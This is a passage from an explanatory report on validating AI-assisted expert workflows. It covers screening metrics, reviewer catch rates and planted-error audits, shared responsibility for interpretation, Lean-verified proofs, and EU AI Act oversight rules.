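An organisation that judges its workflow only by accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, can miss hurried checks and fading skills. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of the model itself. If 1% of incoming reports matter, a model that flags no reports is 99% accurate even though it misses every report that matters.

Real screening programmes come close to this. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that looks for signs of cancer risk in photographs of the mouth. Trained non-specialists took the photographs at community events in eastern Taiwan. The system marked each finding green, yellow or red, and red meant the person should see a specialist.

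Only 16 of the 4,000 results in the main analysis were high-risk lesions. The system was right 98.5% of the time, but it would have scored 99.6% by never showing red. Its value lies in the 12 high-risk lesions it found, which barely affect the accuracy figure. The analysis also left out 533 of the 4,816 photographs (11%), mostly because their quality was too poor to judge them. A validation report should give this share, because someone has to assess those cases another way.

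| Measure | How to compute it | What it trades against |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, also called recall | Real cases found ÷ all real cases | More false alarms to read |
| Precision | Real cases among flagged items ÷ all flagged items | More missed cases |
| Timeliness | Time from the event, or the arrival of data, to a usable finding | Completeness and time for checks |
| Net time saved | Time without AI − time with AI, including checks and repairs | Thoroughness of the checks |
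| Catch rate | Wrong outputs the reviewer detects ÷ all wrong outputs | Reviewer time and false overrides |
| False override rate | Correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong ÷ all correct outputs | Catch rate |

Calibration belongs on the list too if the model's confidence decides what the reviewer sees.

### Sensitivity for a given amount of reading

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question, which can mean screening thousands of abstracts. Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant, and people read the abstracts that an AI tool flags.

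| Tool | Relevant studies found | Relevant studies missed | Abstracts people must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 88% sensitivity, 81% specificity | 176 | 24 | 2,038 |
| Cautious: 96% sensitivity, 44% specificity | 192 | 8 | 5,680 |

The cautious tool finds 16 more studies, but the team has to read about 228 extra abstracts for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the review. To find out which tool screens better, the team should compare them on the same number of abstracts. It can rank the abstracts by each tool's score, take the top 2,000 from each ranking and count how many of the 200 relevant studies they contain. This is recall at a fixed workload. A random 2,000 would contain about 40 of the relevant studies, or 20%.

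Reporting only the work saved can make a poor tool look good. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three older language models on five reviews. When screening abstracts, Llama 3.1 found 90–100% of the relevant studies and reduced the workload by 62–97%. Qwen 2.5 reduced the workload most, by 76–99%, but found only 77–89% of the relevant studies.

Precision depends on how rare the relevant items are, so a test set needs a realistic proportion of them. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, precision reached 93% on a balanced set of 800 abstracts. On 119,695 abstracts from replicated literature searches, the best combinations of model and prompt had a precision of 0.4% to 9.6%. At those rates, people would read about 10 to 250 flagged abstracts for every relevant one.

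Each stage of a workflow also needs its own test. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used AI to repeat a review on the economic burden of pancreatic cancer. The screening tool classified 85–90% of abstracts correctly. The original review, done by people alone, had kept 89 of 1,359, so a tool that rejected every abstract would have been correct about 93% of the time.

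The tool flagged 251 abstracts, and staff rejected 192 of them. After their checks, the AI-assisted review was still missing four abstracts that the original review had kept. At the next stage, full-article review, the AI identified only 17 of the 61 relevant articles. The researchers had improvised that stage with a feature meant for another purpose, so a dedicated tool might do better. Losses also accumulate across stages. If one stage finds 95% of relevant studies and the next keeps 90% of those, the workflow finds about 86%.

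A single person screening abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of excluding a relevant study, according to a 2020 randomised trial cited in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025). The strict tool above, which misses 12%, is about as good as one person by that measure.

Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second screener where a rapid review would otherwise have only one. Because the person and the tool may miss the same studies, a team should measure the pair's sensitivity directly rather than calculate it from their separate scores.

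### Finding outbreaks

Public health agencies have long evaluated surveillance on more than accuracy. The 2001 guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention list nine attributes of a surveillance system: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value positive (another name for precision), representativeness, timeliness and stability. Acceptability means that people and organisations are willing to take part, and stability means that the system works reliably and is available when people need it.

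The guidelines distinguish sensitivity to individual cases from sensitivity to outbreaks, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of detecting each case, independently of the others, and raises an alarm once it has detected three. It would detect 83% of outbreaks with ten cases, but only 18% of those with four. A team responsible for measles in schools might accept 83% but find 18% far too low.

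Validation should also count false alarms across all the districts a desk watches. Even at a false alarm rate of 1% per district per day, a desk that watches 100 districts would average one false alarm a day.

Representativeness means that the system describes what is happening across the whole population. A model that processes English-language news well and other languages badly could have a high average sensitivity and still miss most outbreaks in one community. The desk can check this by calculating sensitivity separately for each language, region or type of source.

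### Timeliness and completeness

US cancer registries normally submit a year's cases to the National Cancer Institute 22 months after the year ends. *Toward real-time reporting of cancer incidence* (Chen, Negoita and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to cut this to two months in the institute's Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER) programme. Registries collect pathology reports electronically, and machine learning extracts the core facts about each tumour from the free text. In a pilot, the two-month data gave cancer rates close to those from the 22-month data, once statisticians had adjusted for cases not yet reported.

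That adjustment relies on past reporting delays. If a registry usually has 95% of its cases by the early deadline and 950 have arrived, statisticians estimate a total of 1,000. If reporting was slower this year and those 950 cases are only 90% of the total, the true total is about 1,056. A real rise in cancer could then look like no change. The adjustment corrects only the totals, so it can't identify the missing patients.

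*The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that relying only on this kind of workflow leaves less opportunity for thorough validation and makes incomplete or inaccurate data more likely. The slower route also produces incomplete data, since the 22-month count for the latest year is generally about 4% below the eventual total, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Incidence Rates Adjusted for Reporting Delay*.

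SEER now publishes early figures as preliminary estimates and advises caution in using them. Those posted in July 2026 cover diagnoses through 2024 and come from data submitted in February 2026, 14 months after the end of 2024. That lag is eight months shorter than the official schedule's but much longer than the two months in the pilot.

The early figures also cover fewer people. SEER included only registries that met three criteria, one of which was having at least 95% of their 2024 cases. Eleven qualified, representing about 22% of the US population. The programme gained speed partly by reducing coverage, which the completeness figure alone does not show.

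In a workflow with expert review, validation should measure the time until the reviewer releases the finding. If a model drafts an alert in three seconds and the draft waits two days for a reviewer, the delay is two days. The validation report should give the time for the slowest tenth of findings as well as the median, because the median can look short even when a queue builds up every weekend.

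### Net time and the amount of review

A vendor may overstate the time AI saves by measuring only how long the draft takes. Suppose a clinician takes 20 minutes to write a letter, and AI can draft it in seconds. Every draft needs an eight-minute check, and 30% need a further 15 minutes of repair, which adds an average of 4.5 minutes per letter. If the share of letters sent with an error that takes 90 minutes to correct also rises by one in 50, that adds an average of 1.8 minutes. The total is 14.3 minutes, so the clinic saves 5.7 minutes per letter rather than 20.

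The time spent on review also depends on how many outputs need it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases. For each case, an AI agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also stated its confidence in the answer. Answers above a chosen confidence level were accepted, and the rest went to a clinician.

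| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases needing review to reach 76% reliability | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, probably because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each make 270 errors in 1,000 cases, and a clinician who is right 90% of the time takes over each model's 300 least confident cases. The clinician makes 30 errors in either workflow. If the reviewed cases include 150 of the first model's errors, another 120 remain and the workflow is 85% accurate. If they include only 90 of the second model's errors, 180 remain and the workflow is 79% accurate.

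Chatrath and colleagues chose the confidence level using one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on others. If an organisation uses the same cases for both steps, it can pick a level that happens to suit those cases but performs worse in use.

The 39.2% and 29.6% are estimates that depend on an assumption about how well the clinicians would perform, which was not measured. To address this, the framework reports the minimum reviewer accuracy needed to meet the target. For example, if the model decides 70% of cases and gets 78% of those right, reviewers must get at least 71% of the remaining cases right for the whole workflow to reach 76%. That may be hard, because the remaining cases are the ones that were difficult for the model.

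An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can start from how much they can review instead. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes how to choose which range of model scores to send to people under a limited review budget. Repeating the calculation for different budgets gives a curve of the best performance possible at each one. But the calculation assumes that reviewers identify every negative case correctly, so a real team would probably perform worse than the curve shows.

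### Testing the reviewer as part of the system

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for validating AI agents in drug development. It requires human review to be "specified as a control and validated as part of the workflow", rather than assuming that adding a reviewer makes a system safe. Organisations first score the risk as though there were no reviewer.

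One of their examples is an agent that plans and runs an epidemiological analysis. It scores 8 out of 10 for autonomy, which they multiply by 1.25 because the results could affect patients indirectly. The resulting score of 10 puts it in the "high" risk category, even though people approve the research question, the choice of patients, the analysis plan and the final report. The organisation can then lower its estimate of the remaining risk to account for controls such as those approvals.

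Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. In one example, an AI system ranks hospitals for a clinical trial, but one component fails to pass on how much capacity each hospital has. A reviewer who sees only the ranking may have no way to notice the omission. Testers could deliberately remove the capacity data and record whether the reviewer stops the ranking from being sent out.

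The framework draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 specialists. Burugupalli and colleagues call the risk multipliers illustrative and say further work should check whether different assessors reach the same results. They have not shown that organisations using the framework catch more failures. But its central requirement is sound, given how many errors reviewers missed in the experiments described earlier.

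The most direct way to meet that demand is an audit with planted errors:

1. Collect errors that the model has really made, and place similar ones in outputs from closed cases.
2. Mix these with outputs known to be correct, and send them to reviewers among their ordinary work.
3. For each item, record whether the reviewer noticed an error, what they changed and how long they took.
4. Remove every planted item before anyone can act on it.

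A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate, so an audit needs correct outputs as much as planted errors. Reviewers should know that audits take place, but not which items are part of one. If planted errors are much more common or more obvious than real ones, the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

Small audits give very imprecise estimates of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewers could be missing most errors or fewer than a quarter of them. With 60 out of 100, the interval is 50% to 69%, and with 120 out of 200 it is 53% to 67%. Even these intervals are too narrow if a few reviewers supply all the answers, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

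Measuring the rate of false overrides also takes a large sample. If reviewers spoil 4 of 200 correct outputs, the rate is 2%, with an interval of about 0.8% to 5%. If they also fix 60% of errors, the break-even formula gives a model error rate of 1.3% at the low end of that interval and 7.7% at the high end, above which review helps. A model that is wrong 5% of the time falls between those thresholds, so this audit would be too small to show whether review does more good than harm.

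### When the AI has influenced the reference standard

All these measures depend on knowing the right answer. In the oral cancer study, three specialists set the reference standard by examining the photographs, but they could also see the AI's green, yellow or red result. Automation bias could therefore affect the answers the researchers used to score the AI.

This would probably make the system look better than it is. As with the pneumothorax alerts in Chicago, a case that the AI and the specialists both miss counts as a correct result. The system found 12 of 16 known high-risk lesions, a sensitivity of 75% (confidence interval 51% to 90%). If the AI and the specialists had both missed four more lesions, the true sensitivity would be 12 of 20, or 60%. The score would also rise if a specialist agreed with a red mark only because the AI had suggested it.

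The specialists rejected 56 of the AI's 68 red results and identified four high-risk lesions that it had not marked red, so they did not simply copy it. All three agreed on 97.5% of their assessments before discussing the cases, but this doesn't rule out bias, since they had all seen the same AI results. Liu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have overstated how well the AI matched expert judgment, and they call for studies with blinded assessment.

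A cleaner design would have specialists read the photographs without seeing the AI's results, and would include a random sample of those the AI had passed as harmless. When missed lesions are rare, this takes a lot of reading: if one in 1,000 unflagged photographs contains a missed lesion, specialists would have to read about 1,000 to find one. Later diagnoses can help identify missed lesions, as interval cancers did in the Swedish mammography trial, but they take time to appear.

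The same problem arises in everyday use if an organisation treats its reviewers' approvals as proof of accuracy. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), one human judgment per output generally can't establish a model's true accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the humans are. If the organisation does know, it can correct the figure:

true accuracy = (share of all outputs approved − share of wrong outputs approved) ÷ (share of correct outputs approved − share of wrong outputs approved)

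If reviewers approve 90% of outputs and wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones, the model's true accuracy depends on how many errors they catch. It is about 90% if they catch 80% of errors, but about 81% if they catch only 44%. A planted-error audit measures how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct outputs.

### An example of a one-page report

The report below and its numbers are invented. A public health desk uses a model to screen news stories and clinic messages for signs of an outbreak. During a four-week trial, the desk received 6,000 stories and messages, and the model flagged 300, as many as the reviewers had time to read. The desk had set the flagging rule before the trial, using older stories and messages. It also kept its previous system running for comparison, with staff skimming everything that came in.

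**Invented example: validation report for an outbreak-screening desk**

| Item | Result | 95% interval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | 60 of 6,000 reports mattered | | Two epidemiologists read every report without seeing the AI's answers; a third settled disagreements |
| Accuracy after review | 99.6% | | Flagging nothing: 99.0% |
| Sensitivity, model alone | 54 of 60 (90%) | 80–95% | |
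| Sensitivity after review | 51 of 60 (85%) | 74–92% | Old system: 48 of 60 (80%) |
| – English reports | 41 of 43 (95%) | 85–99% | Old system: 34 of 43 (79%) |
| – reports in other languages | 10 of 17 (59%) | 36–78% | Old system: 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Precision after review | 51 of 68 alerts (75%) | 64–84% | Model alone: 54 of 300 (18%) |
| Time from arrival to released alert | Median 3 hours; slowest tenth over 14 hours | | Old system: median 20 hours |
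| Staff time | 40 hours: 20 checking flagged reports, 10 repairing drafts, 10 sampling unflagged reports | | Old system: 100 hours |
| Reviewer time per flagged report | 4 minutes | | |
| Catch rate, false alarms | 229 of 246 (93%) | 89–96% | |
| Catch rate, planted errors in draft summaries | 26 of 40 (65%) | 50–78% | |
| False overrides (real warnings dismissed) | 3 of 54 (6%) | 2–15% | |
| Wording test | Reviewers took "likely" to mean anything from 40% to 90% | | Intended meaning: 55–80% |
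| Decision | Use the model for English reports only. Staff keep reading all others. Print the probability range beside "likely". Repeat the test after any change of model. | | |

The new system found 51 of the reports that mattered and the old one found 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results by language matter more for the decision, because the new system found seven more reports in English but four fewer in other languages. The reviewers were good at rejecting false alarms but much worse at spotting wrong facts in the summaries, so the desk should also have them check each place, date and case count against the original report before releasing an alert.

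## Who should answer for the interpretation

A validation report that shows how often a workflow gets the facts right doesn't settle who should answer when someone draws the wrong conclusion from correct facts. Suppose an AI draft correctly reports a small pneumothorax and adds "expected after recent surgery", although the operation was two years ago. A radiologist signs the draft, nobody phones the emergency department, and the patient goes home and becomes dangerously ill.

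Suppose also that the software didn't show the date of the operation, that the hospital allowed 90 seconds per report and ranked its radiologists by speed, and that the developer had heard of the same mistake from two other hospitals and told nobody. The radiologist, the hospital and the developer could each blame one of the others.

### When it is fair to hold someone answerable

Interpretive responsibility includes a duty to give reasons, so it is fair to place it only on someone who was in a position to form reasons of their own. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgment. They would test for five things, which also serve as conditions for holding a reviewer answerable:

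- access to the evidence, meaning the original material and not only the AI's account of it
- competence to interpret that evidence and to recognise how the system tends to fail
- enough time to do so
- authority to change, delay or reject the output
- protection from punishment for using that authority.

Gaube and colleagues explain how an organisation can seem to meet these conditions without doing so. Evidence may exist but arrive late, sit in another system or be hard to notice on the screen. A reviewer may be allowed to intervene but find that doing so takes too much effort or costs too much. Productivity targets can also reward reviewers for accepting output quickly, as the hospital's speed ranking did.

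Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. A radiologist who knew that the date was missing could have deleted the words "expected after recent surgery", so she bears some blame for leaving them in. If the screen had shown a wrong date, she would bear much less. Protection is the most debatable condition, because people expect doctors to refuse unsafe work even at some risk to themselves. A lack of protection therefore reduces a reviewer's blame but doesn't remove it, and the employer shares the blame.

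Approval records alone won't show whether the conditions hold. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality.

### The expert who signs

The case for holding the signing expert answerable is that someone has to take responsibility for the judgment. A radiologist, for example, is the last person to consider a patient's image before others act on the report, and she can explain why she read it as she did. Knowing that she will have to defend her reading also gives her a reason to look carefully.

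The usual objection is that the person who signs can be blamed for failures that are someone else's responsibility. Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failing system and so protects it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea and discusses a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in March 2018.

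The car's software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the person. It warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and was the only party to face criminal liability. If the allegation is true, some blame was fair. But the operator's inattention does not excuse Uber for designing a job that required someone to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do.

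Those who think the signing expert should answer for the interpretation can accept this and keep their view, provided that her responsibility depends on the five conditions. A radiologist should answer for her reading if she has the full record, enough time and real power to hold back the report, but otherwise her signature shows only that she was the last person to handle it.

### The institution that uses the system

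The hospital chose the software, set the 90-second limit and kept the money saved by faster reports. It could have changed any of these before the patient arrived. Chiodo and colleagues summarise a 2022 critique by Green, who argued that human oversight policies generally fail to fix the flaws in controversial government algorithms. He also argued that these policies make the algorithms look legitimate and shield agencies and vendors from accountability. If adding a reviewer relieves a hospital of responsibility, the hospital has less reason to buy a better system or give the reviewer more time.

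But individual people read X-rays, and when a hospital with thousands of staff is responsible for the reading, in practice nobody may be held to account. Institutions may also know little about the systems they buy. Relins and Birks note that an organisation using a proprietary model through a vendor's interface has no access to the model's internals.

A hospital doesn't need that access to work out how many minutes its radiologists have for each report. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming someone to answer for the safety of the whole deployed system, so that responsibility doesn't get lost in the organisation. They also recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and a failure level at which the organisation stops using the system. When an institution doesn't know which tools its staff use, as in the West Midlands Police case, it should answer for that too.

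### The developer that built it

Some faults are too rare for any one institution to recognise. Suppose a model misreads old surgery as recent in one of every 2,000 relevant drafts. A hospital with 500 such drafts a year would see the mistake about once every four years and might take it for a fluke. Across 200 such hospitals, it would happen about 50 times a year. A developer that collects reports from all of them can see the pattern and correct the model.

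The developer can see this pattern only if hospitals notice the mistakes and report them, and a regulator that pooled the same reports could see it too. The developer also knows nothing about the individual patient. With a general-purpose model, it may not even know the task, since a customer can create a new use by writing a new prompt.

These are good reasons to limit the developer's duty. The developer can answer for testing the uses it advertises, stating the model's known weaknesses and acting on reports of failure. In the example, it had two reports and warned nobody, and it is responsible for that failure even though it never saw the patient's X-ray.

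### Sharing responsibility by stage

It seems natural for each party to answer for the part of the work it controls. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as distributed this way, with tasks explicitly allocated to operators, domain experts, developers and compliance officers. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that good oversight depends on relationships between these groups. Professionals learn from colleagues and can help developers curate data and monitor models. She worries that a convincing AI answer will make professionals less likely to ask a colleague. Her essay draws on research into how experts work and does not test whether closer relationships improve review.

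When people share responsibility, each may rely on someone else. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system, even though it had only two designated overseers. Every extra stage also adds a handover where information, such as the date of an operation, can get lost.

A workable division of responsibility would therefore name an owner for each stage and make one person responsible for the final reading. If that person lacked one of the five conditions, responsibility should shift towards whoever could have provided that condition. The table applies this rule to the pneumothorax case.

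| What was needed | Who could have supplied it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | Hospital and developer | The screen left out the date of surgery |
| Competence | Hospital and radiologist | She was qualified to read the image |
| Time | Hospital | She had 90 seconds |
| Authority to refuse | Hospital | She could edit or hold the report |
| Protection when refusing | Hospital | Slower radiologists ranked lower |
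| Warning of a known fault | Developer | It had two reports and told nobody |

On these facts, the hospital and the developer should answer for most of the failure. The radiologist should answer for signing a statement about recent surgery that she had no evidence for and could have removed.

### A gap that nobody fills

Sometimes nobody may be responsible under the rule. Suppose the record is complete, the radiologist has time, the hospital has tested the system and no earlier failure has come to light, yet the model produces a persuasive but wrong reading of an unusual case. In 2004 Matthias called this general kind of case a "responsibility gap". In Chiodo and colleagues' account of the idea, the opacity of a learning machine and the complexity of the organisation around it can hide any immediate source of responsibility.

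One way to prevent such gaps is to require meaningful human control. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as a concept for studying how much influence a person should have over an action, and how much understanding and moral awareness they need. An organisation that followed this idea would not use a system in a role where nobody could have that influence and understanding. But there is no agreed threshold for "meaningful", and a rule about future uses does not help a patient already harmed.

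Blame is only one part of answerability. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the hospital can still owe the patient an explanation, treatment and a change to the workflow. An organisation can accept those duties before it starts using the system, so that the patient has someone to turn to even if nobody is to blame.

### When checking takes as long as doing the work

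Relins and Birks raise a problem for all five positions. They argue that for much of the work now given to general-purpose AI, an organisation can't allow reviewers enough time without giving up the savings it wanted.

They contrast this with narrow AI, such as a tool that estimates whether two photographs show the same face. The tool produces a score with a known error rate, and an officer decides what the score means given the rest of the case, without having to repeat the tool's work. But a language model that summarises an investigation does the officer's analysis and combines findings and interpretation in one text, so checking it means repeating that analysis. Relins and Birks therefore call human review of many such tasks "conceptually incoherent", because people can save time only by checking less thoroughly.

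Some tasks take much less time to check than to do, but the policing argument assumes that checking takes about as long as doing. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 in a minute.

Much professional work falls between these extremes. Suppose an AI system summarises a 300-page case file in 20 statements, each with a page reference. Reading the file at two minutes a page takes ten hours, while checking 20 references at three minutes each takes one hour. The reviewer who checks the references can vouch for what the summary states, but not that it includes everything important, because a crucial warning could be on a page they didn't open. Relins and Birks are therefore right about omissions, but their argument is too strong for statements that a reviewer can check against the file.

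Reviewers can repeat the whole analysis and still save a modest amount of time. The Chicago radiologists examined every image themselves and finished about 16% sooner because the model had done much of the writing.

A quick check can also miss problems. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 test by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its automated checks was often still unfit for use. An organisation should therefore ask reviewers to answer only for what they had time to establish. A reviewer who vouches that the statements match the cited pages is not vouching that the summary is complete, but a form with a single signature box doesn't distinguish between the two.

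### A formal account of the reviewer's influence

How much a reviewer should answer for also depends on how much they could affect the output. Chiodo and colleagues make this precise by treating the person as the oracle in an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory (the mathematical study of what programs can compute). An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue with the answer.

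A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. Being able to stop the program doesn't count. This gives three types of arrangement, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner. The last column applies the same distinctions to radiology.

| Type | Real queries | Route planner | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Driver takes or ignores the one route offered | Radiologist can release or block a draft but not edit it |
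| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | Driver picks from several routes | Radiologist edits and signs a finished draft |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit set in advance | Planner asks about the trip as it goes and may suggest a train | Radiologist and model work through the case together |

Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, and involved interaction to a Turing reduction. A program that can consult its oracle repeatedly can solve more problems than one that can ask the same oracle only one question, as its last step. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction makes the fullest use of a person's knowledge and gives that person more chances to notice a mistake. They want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes settings.

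The formal types don't guarantee that the human contributes to the decision. A lender who always follows the credit score on the screen formally has an endpoint action but adds nothing. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also doesn't account for human limits. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but nobody could use a list that long.

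They also claim that greater involvement unavoidably makes it harder to separate the person's contribution from the model's. The person's contribution is fairly easy to identify when they act only at the end. In a long exchange, the person's answers change what the model does next and the model's outputs change how the person thinks, so even a full log may not show whose contribution caused a failure. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, when the model received the physician's diagnoses first, its own list often contained all of them. If one of those shared diagnoses had harmed a patient, it would have been hard to tell how far the model had independently supported it.

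The difficulty is real, but "unavoidable" is too strong. Chiodo and colleagues argue that a process that is harder to predict is also harder to explain afterwards. But a chess game is hard to predict, and its record still shows every move and who made it. Experts can often identify the mistake that lost the game. Investigators could also rerun a stored session with one of the person's answers changed, although they could only guess how the person would have responded after that.

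The trade-off also concerns tracing the cause of a failure, which is only part of responsibility. A hospital can decide in advance that whoever signs the final diagnosis must be able to defend it, no matter who first suggested it. But Chiodo and colleagues would not make that person solely liable. They suggest that courts might divide liability by each party's contribution to the risk, as UK courts have done in some asbestos cases.

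### When interpretation is the whole task

Qualitative researchers study interviews, comments and other texts to understand what they mean. Two careful researchers can give different accounts of the same interviews, and both can be defensible. The final account has no reference standard, so nobody can calculate what share of its errors a reviewer catches.

*Structuring Human-AI Productive Interdependence by Strategic Level of Automation Selection* (Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo, 2026) describes how the researchers divided such work at Google. An internal survey asks thousands of employees about more than 100 software tools and produces about 10,000 comments or similar pieces of text each time. The researchers decided how much to automate each step by asking how badly a wrong interpretation would damage the study and how hard the AI's work would be to check.

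The researchers first wrote a codebook, a list of labels for what comments are about, and labelled 100 examples themselves. The AI labelled another 900, and people checked every one because these examples would guide the rest of the work. The AI then labelled comments largely on its own, quoting the words it had relied on and explaining its reasoning. It also suggested themes with supporting quotations. The researchers accepted, rejected or reinterpreted the themes, connected them and wrote the final account, using knowledge of the company that the AI lacked.

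This division partly answers the policing argument. Checking whether a quotation supports a theme is quick, so the AI can do more of that work. Judging whether a recommendation is right takes deep knowledge of the organisation, so people keep that task and save less time on it.

The weak point is the labelling that Zhou and colleagues treat as low risk. One wrong label among 10,000 hardly matters, but a repeated mistake can remove a theme altogether. If the AI labels every sarcastic comment as praise, including "Great, another login page", the researchers may never see a theme about tiresome logins. They would be interpreting comments that the AI had already partly interpreted. Zhou and colleagues report no error rates for this stage, and their evidence is a single case from inside one company.

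The researchers must answer for the interpretation by giving reasons, since no accuracy figure can establish that it is sound. They should be able to show which comments support each theme, which don't fit, and how they looked for themes the AI had missed.

### When a computer has checked every step

Mathematics is close to the opposite extreme. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and states that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

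Alpöge released 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but there was no paper to review. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has passed a check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers generally do this checking because there are too many steps for people.

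The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
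4. Several proof checkers, including independent ones written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Software could do almost all of the work for the last three. The first needed people, because Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement but not whether that statement means what mathematicians intend.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody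 could prove it.

A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because readers can mistake a valid proof of it for a proof of the intended theorem. Buzzard looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code. In around 38 of them (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI didn't claim that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

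The Riemann hypothesis had an unusually good safeguard against a formal statement written to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it in Mathlib 16 months before the proof appeared. The formal statements of other theorems are harder to vouch for. The one for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the most irregular of the finite simple groups.

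The Riemann case is also the clearest exception to the policing argument. People took a day to confirm a proof that none of them could have read in that time. They needed computing power, and sometimes a great deal of it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He had the competence and freedom to refuse, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which gave him access to the evidence.

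In the Riemann case, different people can answer for different parts. The experts who vetted Mathlib's statement can defend its meaning, and the developers of the checking programs can defend their tools. Nobody has yet explained the new ideas in the proof, and the certificate isn't meant to explain them. A Lean check also doesn't establish that an accompanying text is correct. Torres describes an October 2026 paper on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In it, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so anyone who signs the written argument still has to check it separately.

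## What laws and professional rules require of the reviewer

The law may not divide responsibility fairly among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. For any rule on expert review, a reader needs to know who must do the review, what it must consist of, and who bears the loss if it fails. Most rules specify the reviewer more clearly than the content of the review.

### The European Union's AI Act

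The AI Act has two main articles on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 sets design requirements, which the provider (usually the developer) must build into the system or pass on as instructions. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

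Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a way that enables them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
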